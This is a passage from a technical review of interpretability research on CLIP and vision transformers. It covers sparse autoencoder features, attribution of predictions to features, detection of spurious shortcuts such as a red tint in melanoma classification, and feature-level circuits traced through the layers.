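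Most of the features respond to both images and text, which makes them easy to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text model and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. For many features, those words fitted the images well. The sparser model scored 0.559 on ImageNet on a measure based on image similarity, against 0.519 for the Prisma SAE and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Sparse CLIP's lead over Prisma is only 0.04. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP to compute a slightly different score, people agreed with it in just 55% of cases where two features differed by less than 0.1.

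Qin and colleagues also connected the sparser model to a language model and steered its answers by suppressing the features for a photograph's correct label and raising those for a random one. Changing one or two features moved the answers towards the new label, while raising many features strongly often made the language model produce abnormally long and confused responses.

These features belong to the new model, so they don't explain the CLIP models that people already use. It is also unclear whether a second training run would produce the same features. Qin and colleagues tracked features during a single run and found that some changed a lot. One first responded to goatees, later to the actor Ryan Gosling, and by the end of training to the footballer David Beckham.

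## Attributing CLIP's predictions to its internal features

A feature can have a clear meaning and be active on an image without affecting the prediction. For example, a feature for indoor scenes might be active on a photograph of a dog without changing how well the photograph matches the caption "a photo of a dog". Stevens and colleagues suppressed hand-picked features to test their effect on predictions. Attribution estimates every feature's contribution at once, so researchers can also look for contributions that nobody expected.

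### Dividing CLIP's output among its attention heads

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), an early attempt at attribution in CLIP, splits up the image vector without using dictionaries. Because of the residual stream, this vector is a sum of contributions from attention layers and MLPs. Each attention layer's contribution is also a sum, over the image patches and over the layer's heads, which are parallel units that each combine the patches in their own proportions. After the final projection, researchers can compare each piece with captions.

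To find out which parts of CLIP matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over many images. In ViT-L, a large model, averaging out the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging out the attention layers also had little effect, except for the last four.

They then described the 64 heads in those four layers with sentences from a pool of 3,498, most of them written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm picks the sentence whose text vector accounts for the most variation in a head's outputs, removes that vector's direction from the outputs and from the remaining sentences' vectors, and repeats. The top sentences for one head mention Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro, and those for another mention numbers of people.

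When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express, and averaged out the rest, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy. Almost any 60 sentences would cover most of the 64 dimensions along which a head in ViT-L can vary its output, so this result is limited evidence for the sentences they used. Those sentences also beat random directions at every number tested, from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence.

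Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to reduce a known type of error. The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to misclassify a bird on the wrong background. They averaged out the heads whose descriptions concerned places or positions in the image, which raised ViT-L's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out the best of five random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7%. In the larger ViT-H, averaging out the chosen heads raised worst-case accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

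The method measures only a head's direct contribution to the output, and some heads had no clear role. Heads are also coarse units. The same head responds to both Arizona and Rio de Janeiro, so removing it removes both places.

### Relevance in convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, researchers could already attribute a prediction to single channels. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues passed the score for a class backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. By restricting this flow to one channel, they could show how much the channel contributed and where in the image. In one example, a "fur" channel contributed more to the answer "dog" than an "eye" channel did. They also found that the images that activate a channel most are not always the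 ones where it contributes most to the prediction.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with automatic labels. To label a channel, SemanticLens passes the images that most activate it through CLIP or a similar model, averages the resulting vectors and compares the average with the vectors for words. In a ResNet50 classifier, the class "ox" depended partly on channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear with oxen in ImageNet. When the researchers generated pictures that combined all three but contained no ox, the classifier included "ox" in its top five answers for more than half of them.

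However, concept relevance propagation was not yet available for vision transformers, so extending this kind of audit to CLIP required another way to compute relevance.

### Estimating how much a feature adds to a match

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used SAE features and gradients. They trained TopK SAEs, with 30,000 features and 64 active at a time, on CLIP's class token after the last transformer layer. From that point, CLIP only has to normalise the vector, project it into the shared space and compute its cosine similarity *y* with a caption's vector. Using the gradient shortcut for the effect of zeroing a unit, they estimate the relevance of feature *j* to that similarity as

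Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ is the feature's activation.

Dreyer and colleagues also derived what the formula amounts to. If one offset in the normalisation step is small, relevance is a positive factor, proportional to the activation, multiplied by

cos(feature, caption) − y × cos(feature, image)

The first term alone is the "logit lens", a common shortcut that compares a feature's direction with the output and ignores the rest of the image. The second term is needed because cosine similarity depends on the image vector's direction, not its length, so a feature that fits the caption poorly can lower the similarity by turning the image vector away from the caption's vector.

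Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to a caption, and two features each have a similarity of 0.5 to the image. If the first feature has a similarity of 0.25 to the caption, the result is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.10, so the feature helps the match. If the second has a similarity of 0.12 to the caption, the result is 0.12 − (0.5 × 0.30) = −0.03, so removing that feature would slightly improve the match, although it would appear helpful under the logit lens.

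Scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the similarity unchanged, so the relevances always add up to zero once the SAE's offset and reconstruction error are included. The relevances can rank features, but they are not shares of the score.

To test the ranking, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They set the ten most relevant features to zero one after another and measured how quickly the similarity to the class name fell. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every feature at zero and restoring the most relevant first. Activation times gradient did well in both tests. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten steps, did somewhat better when many features were removed but required about ten times as much computation.

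Ranking features by activation alone did worse. In the two largest models, removing or restoring the most active feature had odd effects, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a sign that a highly active feature may contribute nothing to the output or even counteract it.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a set of example images. But the estimate only has to predict what happens over the last few simple operations in the network. The ranking also depends on the images used to compute it. With relevance averaged over 500 random images instead of images of the class in question, the logit lens did best.

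### Finding features that should not matter

Dreyer and colleagues scored how well each feature's meaning fits a label, as SemanticLens does, because relevance doesn't show whether a feature should influence the answer. A separate model, Mobile-CLIP, turns the images that most activate the feature into vectors. The alignment score is the similarity between the average of these vectors and the label's text vector, minus the average's similarity to the vector for an empty caption. A positive score means that the label fits the feature better than an empty caption does.

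Dreyer and colleagues used these measures in two searches. One looked for features with high relevance and low alignment to any expected label, which here meant any class name in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. It found features for clip art, video-game renderings, US states, watermarks, car logos and the letter O. Because this search was not tied to any caption, they used strong activation as a stand-in for relevance. The search therefore shows only that these features might matter.

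The other search looks for features that contribute more than usual to a particular class. It computes

z = (relevance − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken from real images of the class. Suppose a feature's relevance to "crane" averages 0.01 on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If its relevance is 0.04 on a photograph of a building site, z is 6, well above the threshold of 3.

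Dreyer and colleagues ran this search on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with a fifth of ImageNet's training images. For each class, they considered only images that CLIP matched strongly with the class name but that showed something else. They inspected the flagged features by hand and sorted 232 failures into four kinds.

The table also shows how much a fuller class description improved the AUC, which is the probability that a real image of the class scores higher than a misleading one.

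| Kind of failure | Cases | Typical problem | Change in AUC with a fuller description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | "Crane" matches both the bird and the machine | +0.135 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | Part of a name such as "Egyptian cat" is enough for a match | +0.060 |
| Lettering | 21 | Writing in the picture raises the score | +0.068 |
| Dataset artefacts | 57 | Something that often accompanies the object raises the score | −0.001 |

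About two thirds of the failures therefore come from the wording of the class names. When CLIP matches a construction crane with the word "crane", its image model may have recognised the machine perfectly well. This would explain why a fuller description helps with ambiguous words and does nothing for dataset artefacts. (The gain for lettering is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance.)

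The count of 232 is not a failure rate, because with 30,000 features and 1,000 classes, a threshold of three standard deviations will also flag many harmless combinations, and Dreyer and colleagues don't report how many they discarded. A feature that is almost never active on real images of a class has a tiny standard deviation, so even a small contribution on other images can produce a large z.

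They also compared caption matching with linear classifiers, which learn weights on CLIP's image vectors from labelled examples. The linear classifiers handled ambiguous words and lettering much better. They learn from pictures of the class, so the two meanings of "crane" don't affect them. But they were more prone to errors from dataset artefacts, because if most labelled pictures of an object share a background, a classifier can lower its training error by using the background.

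That explanation is sensible, but the choice of test cases probably exaggerates the contrast. The search targeted images on which caption matching had failed, which puts captions at a disadvantage in the first comparison. The artefact tests included 50 faults that other researchers had found in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet is especially likely to learn those.

### A shortcut in skin-lesion classification

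The most practical example in *From What to How* is melanoma detection. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. The training set had 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others from ISIC 2019, a public collection. They trained the SAE on that collection and two later ones, from 2020 and 2024.

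Two of the features most relevant to the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint, which the researchers considered an artefact of the background. Their mean relevances were 4.9% and 2.8%. A classifier that uses a reddish tint as evidence against melanoma could miss cancers because of the lighting or the patient's skin.

To check this, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red channel of the test images, capping values at the maximum. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the tint mainly shifted answers towards "not melanoma". That shift would be serious for patients, because the classifier would miss about 40% of melanomas instead of 20%.

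They then trained a second classifier to rely less on the tint. They computed a "red" direction by subtracting the average vector of non-melanoma images with a weak red feature from that of non-melanoma images with a strong one. During training, they moved each image vector a random distance forwards or backwards along this direction. This made redness less predictive of the diagnosis, and doubling the red channel lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

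This is a good example of how attribution can lead to a repair. Dreyer and colleagues used their search to identify a possible fault, confirmed that the classifier was sensitive to red by doubling the red channel of the images, and reduced that sensitivity with a targeted change in training. However, doubling the red channel is a drastic edit, especially for pictures of skin, and it changes much more than one feature. They could have linked the fault to the feature more closely by setting the feature to zero in the reddened images and checking whether the classifier then detected the melanomas it had missed.

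It is also uncertain whether the feature was only an artefact. In the second classifier, it counted slightly *towards* melanoma. The researchers note that this would be medically valid if the redness belonged to the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red or pink. The same feature may respond to both kinds of redness. If so, suppressing it entirely would discard useful evidence.

### Is activation a poor guide to importance?

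*MICLIP* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) more broadly criticizes methods that name a neuron or feature after the images that activate it most. A large activation doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the concept, and a negative activation can support a prediction. Labels based on the input are particularly misleading when the model gets an image wrong, because they describe what is in the picture rather than what led to the answer.

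Shi and colleagues instead learn a linear map from a model's activations into CLIP's shared space. They ran 100,000 ImageNet images through the model under study and trained the map to place each activation vector near both CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's text vector for the class that the model *predicted*. Because the map is linear, the result for a whole activation is the sum of the results for its parts, so they can put a single neuron or SAE direction through the map and look for the nearest words.

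The first test used the final layer of two classifiers, where each neuron's output is the score for one class and the correct label is known. MICLIP labeled all 1,000 neurons correctly, against about 95% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for words. This test is easy for MICLIP because the predicted classes it trains on come directly from those neurons. A simple rule based on activation values was also right 99.4% of the time.

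The intervention tests are more informative. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues picked the five most closely related neurons or SAE features in an earlier layer and either doubled them or set them to zero. If they chose well, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it.

In CLIP, doubling the SAE features selected by MICLIP raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, and zeroing them lowered it by 17.7. Selecting the features with the highest average activation for the class instead gave a rise of 0.4 points and a fall of 15.9. In a ResNet50, however, selecting by activation worked slightly better, with a rise of 4.3 points and a fall of 12.0, compared with 3.9 and 11.0 for MICLIP.

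The results for single neurons in CLIP support the criticism more clearly. Zeroing the five most active neurons lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, but doubling them also lowered it, by 8.1. Doubling neurons that specifically supported the class should not lower accuracy. These neurons may be coordinates with large values that the model depends on for almost everything, so any change to them lowers accuracy. MICLIP's neurons changed accuracy in the expected directions, but only by 1.1 and 1.5 points.

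Activation therefore seems to be a poor guide for neurons and a fair one for SAE features. SAE activations are usually positive and sparse, so a feature that is strongly active for one class is more likely to be specific to it. Activation is also a factor in Dreyer and colleagues' relevance formula, in which the caption determines whether the contribution is positive or negative.

MICLIP's training finds parts of the activation that accompany a predicted class but may not cause the prediction, so MICLIP doesn't measure that contribution. Training on predicted classes alone gave slightly better SAE results for two of the three models on ImageNet, but training on images alone did better on a separate set of textures. The full method is a compromise between the two. Shi and colleagues didn't compare MICLIP with gradient attribution, so it is unclear which better identifies the features a model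 uses.

### Gradients, labels and the layers before

Gradients in vision transformers are often unstable. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the structure of the layers. An attention layer multiplies its input X by weights L(X) that it computes from the same input. The gradient therefore has two parts, one from the multiplication and one from how L(X) changes with X. The second part can be very large even when the weights barely vary.

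A layer's gradient can swing widely even when the layer nearly copies its input. For example, if a layer with a single input *x* outputs w(x) × x, where w(x) = 1 + 0.1 sin(100x), the weight stays between 0.9 and 1.1. But near x = 1, the gradient swings between about −9 and 11 because the weight changes quickly with x. Wróbel and colleagues drop the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights and average the rest over slightly moved and noisy copies of the image. The resulting maps are steadier, but the method treats the attention weights as fixed, so the maps don't show why the model attended to particular patches.

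Other work also finds that transformers disrupt attribution methods. *LibraGrad* (2024) attributes the problem to components that unbalance the flow of gradients, which stays balanced in ordinary convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods and notes that modern variants of the vision transformer break the assumptions behind these methods. Both studies concern maps of important pixels, for which the gradient must pass through the whole network. Dreyer and colleagues' gradient passes through only the final normalisation, projection and comparison, so it avoids nearly all of this noise. They state that their method works at any layer, but tested it only at the last.

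The labels are a more immediate weakness, because a feature can only receive a name from the list, and the model that assigns the names may share CLIP's faults. If Mobile-CLIP also confuses the two kinds of crane, a feature for construction machinery could get a high alignment score for the bird class, and the search for poorly aligned features would miss it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries to improve the names by using contrasting examples, including for an SAE on skin lesions. Even a correct name may be incomplete, because two CLIP features with similar meanings can differ in how much they depend on context. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a separate score for this dependence.

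Attribution from the last layer also doesn't show how CLIP computed the feature. In the melanoma example, it can't show whether the redness came from the lesion or the surrounding skin, because by then the class token has combined information from the whole image. Achtibat and colleagues followed relevance further back in convolutional networks. In one bird photograph, they traced a channel for animals on branches to earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Doing the same in CLIP requires attributing features in one layer to features in the layers before it, and those gradients do have to pass through attention.

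## Tracing a vision transformer's decision from feature to feature

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, traced features back through the network to the earlier features that produce them. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at successive layers of three vision transformers, labelled thousands of features by hand, and linked features in neighbouring layers into circuits. They call the resulting graph, in which SAE features replace the residual stream, the "residual replacement model". Its circuits run from colours and lines in the first layer to the predicted class, further than the Circuits researchers followed any decision in InceptionV1.

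### Labelling features layer by layer

The three models are DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images, all of the common twelve-layer size. For each layer, Kim and colleagues tried TopK SAEs with a range of dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, and kept one that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features to reach that level.

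Before labelling anything, the researchers checked whether features were easier to interpret than neurons (here, single coordinates of the residual stream). At each layer they drew a random mixture of 640 features and neurons and rated each one as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether it was a feature or a neuron. People who study interpretability may see patterns too readily, so 16 students with no background in the field also rated examples, for about two hours each. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable than neurons at every layer.

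As with Pach and colleagues' scores, the coordinates of a residual stream are a weak baseline. The differences between layers are more informative. Ratings were higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where Kim and colleagues found features that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The SAEs might also be worse there. Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar in a different set of SAEs for CLIP, where some features in layers 3 and 9 were clear but many in layers 5 and 7 stayed ambiguous. Their random SAEs would have been a stronger baseline than neurons for Kim and colleagues' ratings.

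The raters saw the images that activate a feature most, the patches where it is strongest, and the classes associated with it. The patches are especially useful in early layers, where a feature may activate on a single patch and the whole image gives little clue to its meaning.

In later layers, the patch where a feature is most active can be misleading, because attention has mixed in information from the rest of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of CLIP features back to the input patches that caused them. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. They inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a large CLIP model and found this mismatch in about 14% of them at layer 22,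 but in very few before layer 9. Labels based on the most active patches are therefore more reliable in early layers than in late ones.

Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features per layer in layers 0 to 10 of each model, 6,600 in all. They cross-checked the labels and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and background, with separate categories for polysemantic and uninterpretable features. Early layers contain mostly features for colours, lines and other patterns that fit inside one patch. Later layers contain more features for objects and their parts. One feature in layer 5, for example, responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

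Dividing the image into patches affects the early features. For example, a feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners only when the corner lies within a single patch. InceptionV1 has no fixed patch grid because its filters slide across the image in small steps.

### Curve detectors and position detectors

Some of the labelled features looked like curve detectors. Kim and colleagues tested them by repeating the experiment from *Curve Detectors* with drawings that had a curve in every patch. In the supervised ViT's second layer, each of these features responded to curves at a particular orientation, and together they covered all orientations. The Distill team had found curve detectors only in convolutional networks, so the result is evidence that the same kind of feature forms in a very different architecture.

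The resemblance may be looser than the plots suggest. InceptionV1's curve detectors in mixed3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and such a curve bends by only about 15 degrees across a patch 16 pixels wide. The curves drawn for the ViT had to fit into such patches, so the experiment mostly tested shorter or tighter curves. Kim and colleagues also plotted the strongest response at each orientation across all curvatures, so the plots don't show how much a feature's response depends on curvature.

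They too used ordinary SAEs, so Fel and colleagues' objection about InceptionV1 also applies here. The full circle of detectors doesn't show whether the ViT has many curve features or one.

Position detectors are easier to verify, because the true position of every patch is known. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so the three models add a learned vector for position to each patch before the first layer. To find features that carry this information, Kim and colleagues measured the mutual information between a patch's position and whether the feature fires there:

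I = average over positions of [pᵢ log(pᵢ/p) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p))]

where pᵢ is how often the feature fires at position *i* and p is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in a single row of a 14 by 14 grid, and never outside it, scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The threshold for a position detector was 0.05, and the results changed little with other reasonable thresholds.

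In early layers, these features respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they respond to more diffuse regions, which together cover the whole image.

Covering the image doesn't show that the model uses the features, but a later study tested this directly. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 3,840 features near the start of a supervised ViT and found 20 that respond to bands of rows or columns. They then moved these features' activations between patches without changing the image. Across three classifiers, this lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than a control in which each patch received the activations from the same position in another image. The control lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The classifiers therefore depend on the positions these features encode, not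 merely on the features being active.

The 20 features don't hold all the information about position. When Mannes and colleagues set them to zero, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to read a patch's exact position from the supervised ViT's activations fell from 99.7% to 22.9%. Adding back the SAE's reconstruction error raised accuracy to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model, so a good deal of positional information was in the part of the activation that the SAE had missed.

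### How to build a circuit

In the residual replacement model, every SAE feature at every layer is a node. Each layer also has a node for the SAE's reconstruction error, so that the graph includes what the features fail to capture. Edges connect the nodes in one layer to those in the next.

The importance of an edge from a feature *u* to a feature *d* is an estimate of how much *u* changes the prediction by way of *d*:

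importance = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

Here *m* is the model's score for the class minus its average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of *u* over the dataset. This extends the gradient approximation of activation patching to a path with two steps.

Suppose a "green" feature has a median activation of 1 and an activation of 5 on a picture of an apple. Each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to a "green fruit" feature in the next layer, and each unit of "green fruit" adds 0.2 to the score for "Granny Smith". The importance of the edge from "green" to "green fruit" is 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. If "green" also activates a "lawn" feature that has no effect on the score, the importance of that edge is zero, however strong the connection.

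To choose the circuit, Kim and colleagues start at the last layer and take the *k* nodes that matter most to the class score. In the layer before, they take the *k* nodes whose edges to the nodes already chosen have the largest total importance. They repeat this until they reach the first layer.

Earlier work on language models had ranked each node by its total effect through all the nodes in the next layer, including those outside the circuit. For example, one feature might contribute 0.4 through nodes in the circuit and 0.1 through others, while a second contributes 0.2 and 0.6. The older rule would rank the second higher, at 0.8 against 0.5, although most of its effect bypasses the circuit. The new rule ranks the first higher because it counts only the effect through nodes in the circuit.

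In the supervised ViT, a feature at any of the 197 positions could affect a feature at any other, which makes nearly 39,000 possible connections for every pair of features. Kim and colleagues combine these into one edge. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster than finding the connections position by position, because they can add up the downstream feature over all positions, weighted by its effect on the score, and then take the gradient of that sum. The calculation takes a few seconds per image.

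These gradients pass through whole transformer layers, where they are often unreliable, so Kim and colleagues adapted LibraGrad to correct them. Normalisation, for example, divides an activation vector by its standard deviation, which makes contributions computed as activation times gradient add up to zero, as they did at CLIP's output. If the backward pass treats the divisor as a constant, the contributions add up to the actual result. The SAEs also normalise their inputs, so Kim and colleagues applied the same correction there.

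### How much of a prediction survives

Kim and colleagues evaluated circuits on 1,500 ImageNet validation images. Their main measure is faithfulness, which rescales a circuit's class score so that 0% is the score with every node replaced by its median and 100% is the complete model's score. They computed it for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve.

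| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, new rule and corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, older rule | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, new rule | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, new rule and corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement over the older method comes from correcting the gradients. On CLIP, the correction adds 30 points, while the new selection rule adds only 1.5. This is good evidence that noisy gradients were a serious obstacle to tracing circuits in vision transformers, and that correcting them helps even when ranking internal features rather than pixels.

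The 94.1% faithfulness figure is an average over circuits of all the sizes tested, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction is preserved by a circuit small enough for a person to study. The circuits Kim and colleagues illustrate are that small, with three nodes per layer, which is close to the smallest size tested.

The large advantage of SAE features over neurons also depends on which neurons are used, because the hidden neurons of an MLP are more likely to be meaningful units than residual coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in a language model on subject-verb agreement. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. With a better attribution method, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and the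 circuits were as sparse as those made of SAE features. These results may not hold for images, but the comparison with residual coordinates doesn't show whether a ViT needs an SAE.

Completeness, the second measure, is much less useful. It tests whether the model needs the circuit by replacing the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact. Kim and colleagues report 100% minus the share of the score that remains, so a high number means heavy damage. Their feature circuits reach 99.6% to 99.8%, but random feature circuits also reach 78.1% on the supervised ViT, 84.4% on CLIP and 90.1% on DINOv2, because removing enough features of any kind will ruin the model's prediction. The problem is even clearer with neuron circuits. With the older rule and uncorrected gradients, they scored 95.2% for completeness on the supervised ViT, but their faithfulness was 23.0%, slightly worse than that of neurons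 chosen at random.

Neither measure tests the edges, because a set of features could preserve the class score without affecting one another as the graph indicates. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the circuit's nodes from one layer and measured how far the activations of its nodes in later layers fell. The average reduction, which they call causality, was 54.5% for the supervised ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with between 31% and 36% for random circuits.

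The edges therefore contain real information about which features influence which, though removing the supposed sources of a later activation left nearly half of it intact on average. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that Rajaram and colleagues had designed for convolutional networks. It matched the causality of their own method on DINOv2 and slightly exceeded it on the other two models, but its faithfulness was only 36.7% to 56.3%. It looks for strong influences between layers, whether or not they affect the final answer.

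### Recognising a Granny Smith

The paper's worked example is a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, which the supervised ViT classifies correctly. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit's features respond mainly to the colour green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and more specific features for round fruit appear by layer 8. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues into the last layer, where it has the largest effect on the class score.

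Much of this sequence just carries information forward from one layer to the next. Because of the residual stream, a "green" feature in one layer tends to reappear in the next with nearly the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit always included these closest matches, and that in most pairs of layers the strongest edges connected them. An edge from green to green shows that the model kept the information, so the steps where a new feature appears need more explanation.

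The most important of those steps is from layer 8 to layer 9, where the specific apple feature first appears. "Green" and "round fruit" may combine there, but this is also one of two places in the circuit where the error node seems to contribute heavily to the next layer. Part of what the model uses to identify a round green fruit as a Granny Smith therefore seems to be something that the SAE did not capture and nobody has labelled.

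Kim and colleagues see a clearer combination between layers 3 and 4, where two features have edges of similar strength to the same later feature. The directions of the two features have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to that of the later feature, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. This is weak evidence of a combination, because any two perpendicular directions with those individual similarities would reach 0.65 when added, and another single feature in layer 3 reaches 0.68. A better test would be to suppress each of the two features separately, and then both together.

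Most people would also have guessed the order of the apple circuit, so it is easy to accept without much evidence. A more demanding test would suppress the round-shape features in layer 6 and check whether the apple feature in layer 9 weakens, or recolour the apple red. Kim and colleagues report the average causality of many circuits but no such experiment on this one.

The same features recur in other circuits, which gives some reassurance about their labels, since a label invented to suit one picture would be less likely to make sense in another. In DINOv2, two features labelled "animal eye" appear in the circuits for both a hare and a goose. In CLIP, a feature for buttons appears in the circuits for a mobile phone and an oscilloscope.

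Some paths are less obvious than the apple's. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a street sign, the lettering activates a feature for stripes, then one for diagonal lines, then one for curves. Features for letters and numerals appear from layer 3 onwards and later combine with a feature for wide boards. For a tabby cat, features for whiskers and eyes contribute to one for the cat's face, which joins features for stripes and fur.

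Each of these circuits explains the model's decision on a single image. Kim and colleagues compared circuits with 100 features per layer and found that those for two images of the same class overlapped increasingly towards the end of the network, while those for different classes had little in common throughout. The model can therefore reach the same late features through different earlier ones for two images of the same class, and averaging their circuits might produce a diagram that is accurate for neither image.

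### The curve circuit

The same procedure can explain an internal feature instead of a class. Kim and colleagues chose a feature in layer 3 of the supervised ViT that detects the upper half of a curve, replaced the class score in the formula with its activation, and traced that feature's sources.

The circuit has colour-contrast features in layer 0, which feed a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors contribute to a simpler curve detector in layer 2, which combines with more line detectors to produce the feature in layer 3. The sequence resembles the curve circuit that the Distill team read from InceptionV1's weights. Kim and colleagues found similar combinations of lines at different angles in DINOv2 and CLIP.

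This similarity is more interesting than the existence of curve detectors because it concerns how two very different networks build them. However, the evidence is less detailed than for InceptionV1, where the weights showed that the small curves had to lie along an arc. An edge in the ViT circuit adds up the connections between all positions, so it can't show whether the lines form an arc, a cross or scattered strokes. Kim and colleagues found plausible components of a curve but not the rule for arranging them, and unlike the Distill team, they did not build a replacement from the circuit.

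Position detectors combine in a similar way. One feature in layer 3 of the supervised ViT responds to the left side of an object. Its circuit begins with sharply localised position detectors in layer 0, which contribute to a broader one in layer 1, but the error node in layer 2 is also important. In a clearer example from CLIP, detectors for the bottom of the image and for objects both contribute to a feature for background at the bottom of the image.

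### Removing misleading features

A circuit can also show when a model relies on something that merely accompanies an object. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti. In the supervised ViT's circuit for one such photograph, the "freight car" feature in layer 10 depends on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

Kim and colleagues examined seven classes in which other researchers had already found this kind of shortcut. For each class, they built a circuit with three nodes per layer from a single image, picked out the misleading feature by hand and suppressed it. The suppressed features were for graffiti (freight car), bird feeders (hummingbird), eucalyptus (koala), water jets (fireboat), labels (hard disc), houses by a river (gondola) and tennis courts or players (racket).

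The test used images that contain the misleading object but not the class, such as graffiti without a freight car, and measured how well the class score separates them from real examples of the class. The intervention raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. An existing method called SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. One feature per class, found from one image, produced almost 80% of SpuFix's improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that the circuits identify features the model uses, because it comes from an intervention whose effect carried over to other images.

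Overall accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the seven edited classes could have fallen much more. They make up only 0.7% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a 14-point drop across all seven would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. For example, a model that ignores eucalyptus may miss some koalas in eucalyptus trees. Accuracy for each edited class would show whether that happened.

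The test was also easier than finding an unknown fault because Kim and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for in every class. A person had to recognise it among the nodes. They give no results for suppressing a different feature from the same circuit, which would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right one. Dreyer and colleagues' search of CLIP did not require knowing the shortcuts in advance, so it could be used to find suspicious features, and Kim and colleagues' method could then show what contributes to them.

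### Between the patches

Combining all positions into one edge makes the circuits small enough to read, but it can hide a feature that matters. If a feature raises the class score by 0.5 at one patch and lowers it by 0.5 at another, the edge has an importance of zero and the feature may drop out of the circuit. Kim and colleagues argue that neighbouring patches often carry similar information, so little is lost. That seems fair for a patch of green skin in the middle of an apple, but less convincing for shapes, which depend on how patches relate to each other.

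The meaning of some DINOv2 features depends mostly on where they fire. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a dictionary with 32,000 features, reported that classification in DINOv2 uses "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the object. Averaged over the image, such a feature looks like a fairly active background feature, and only a map of its activations shows the object-shaped hole. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some connections between positions may be important, especially those involving the class token, and leave them for later work.

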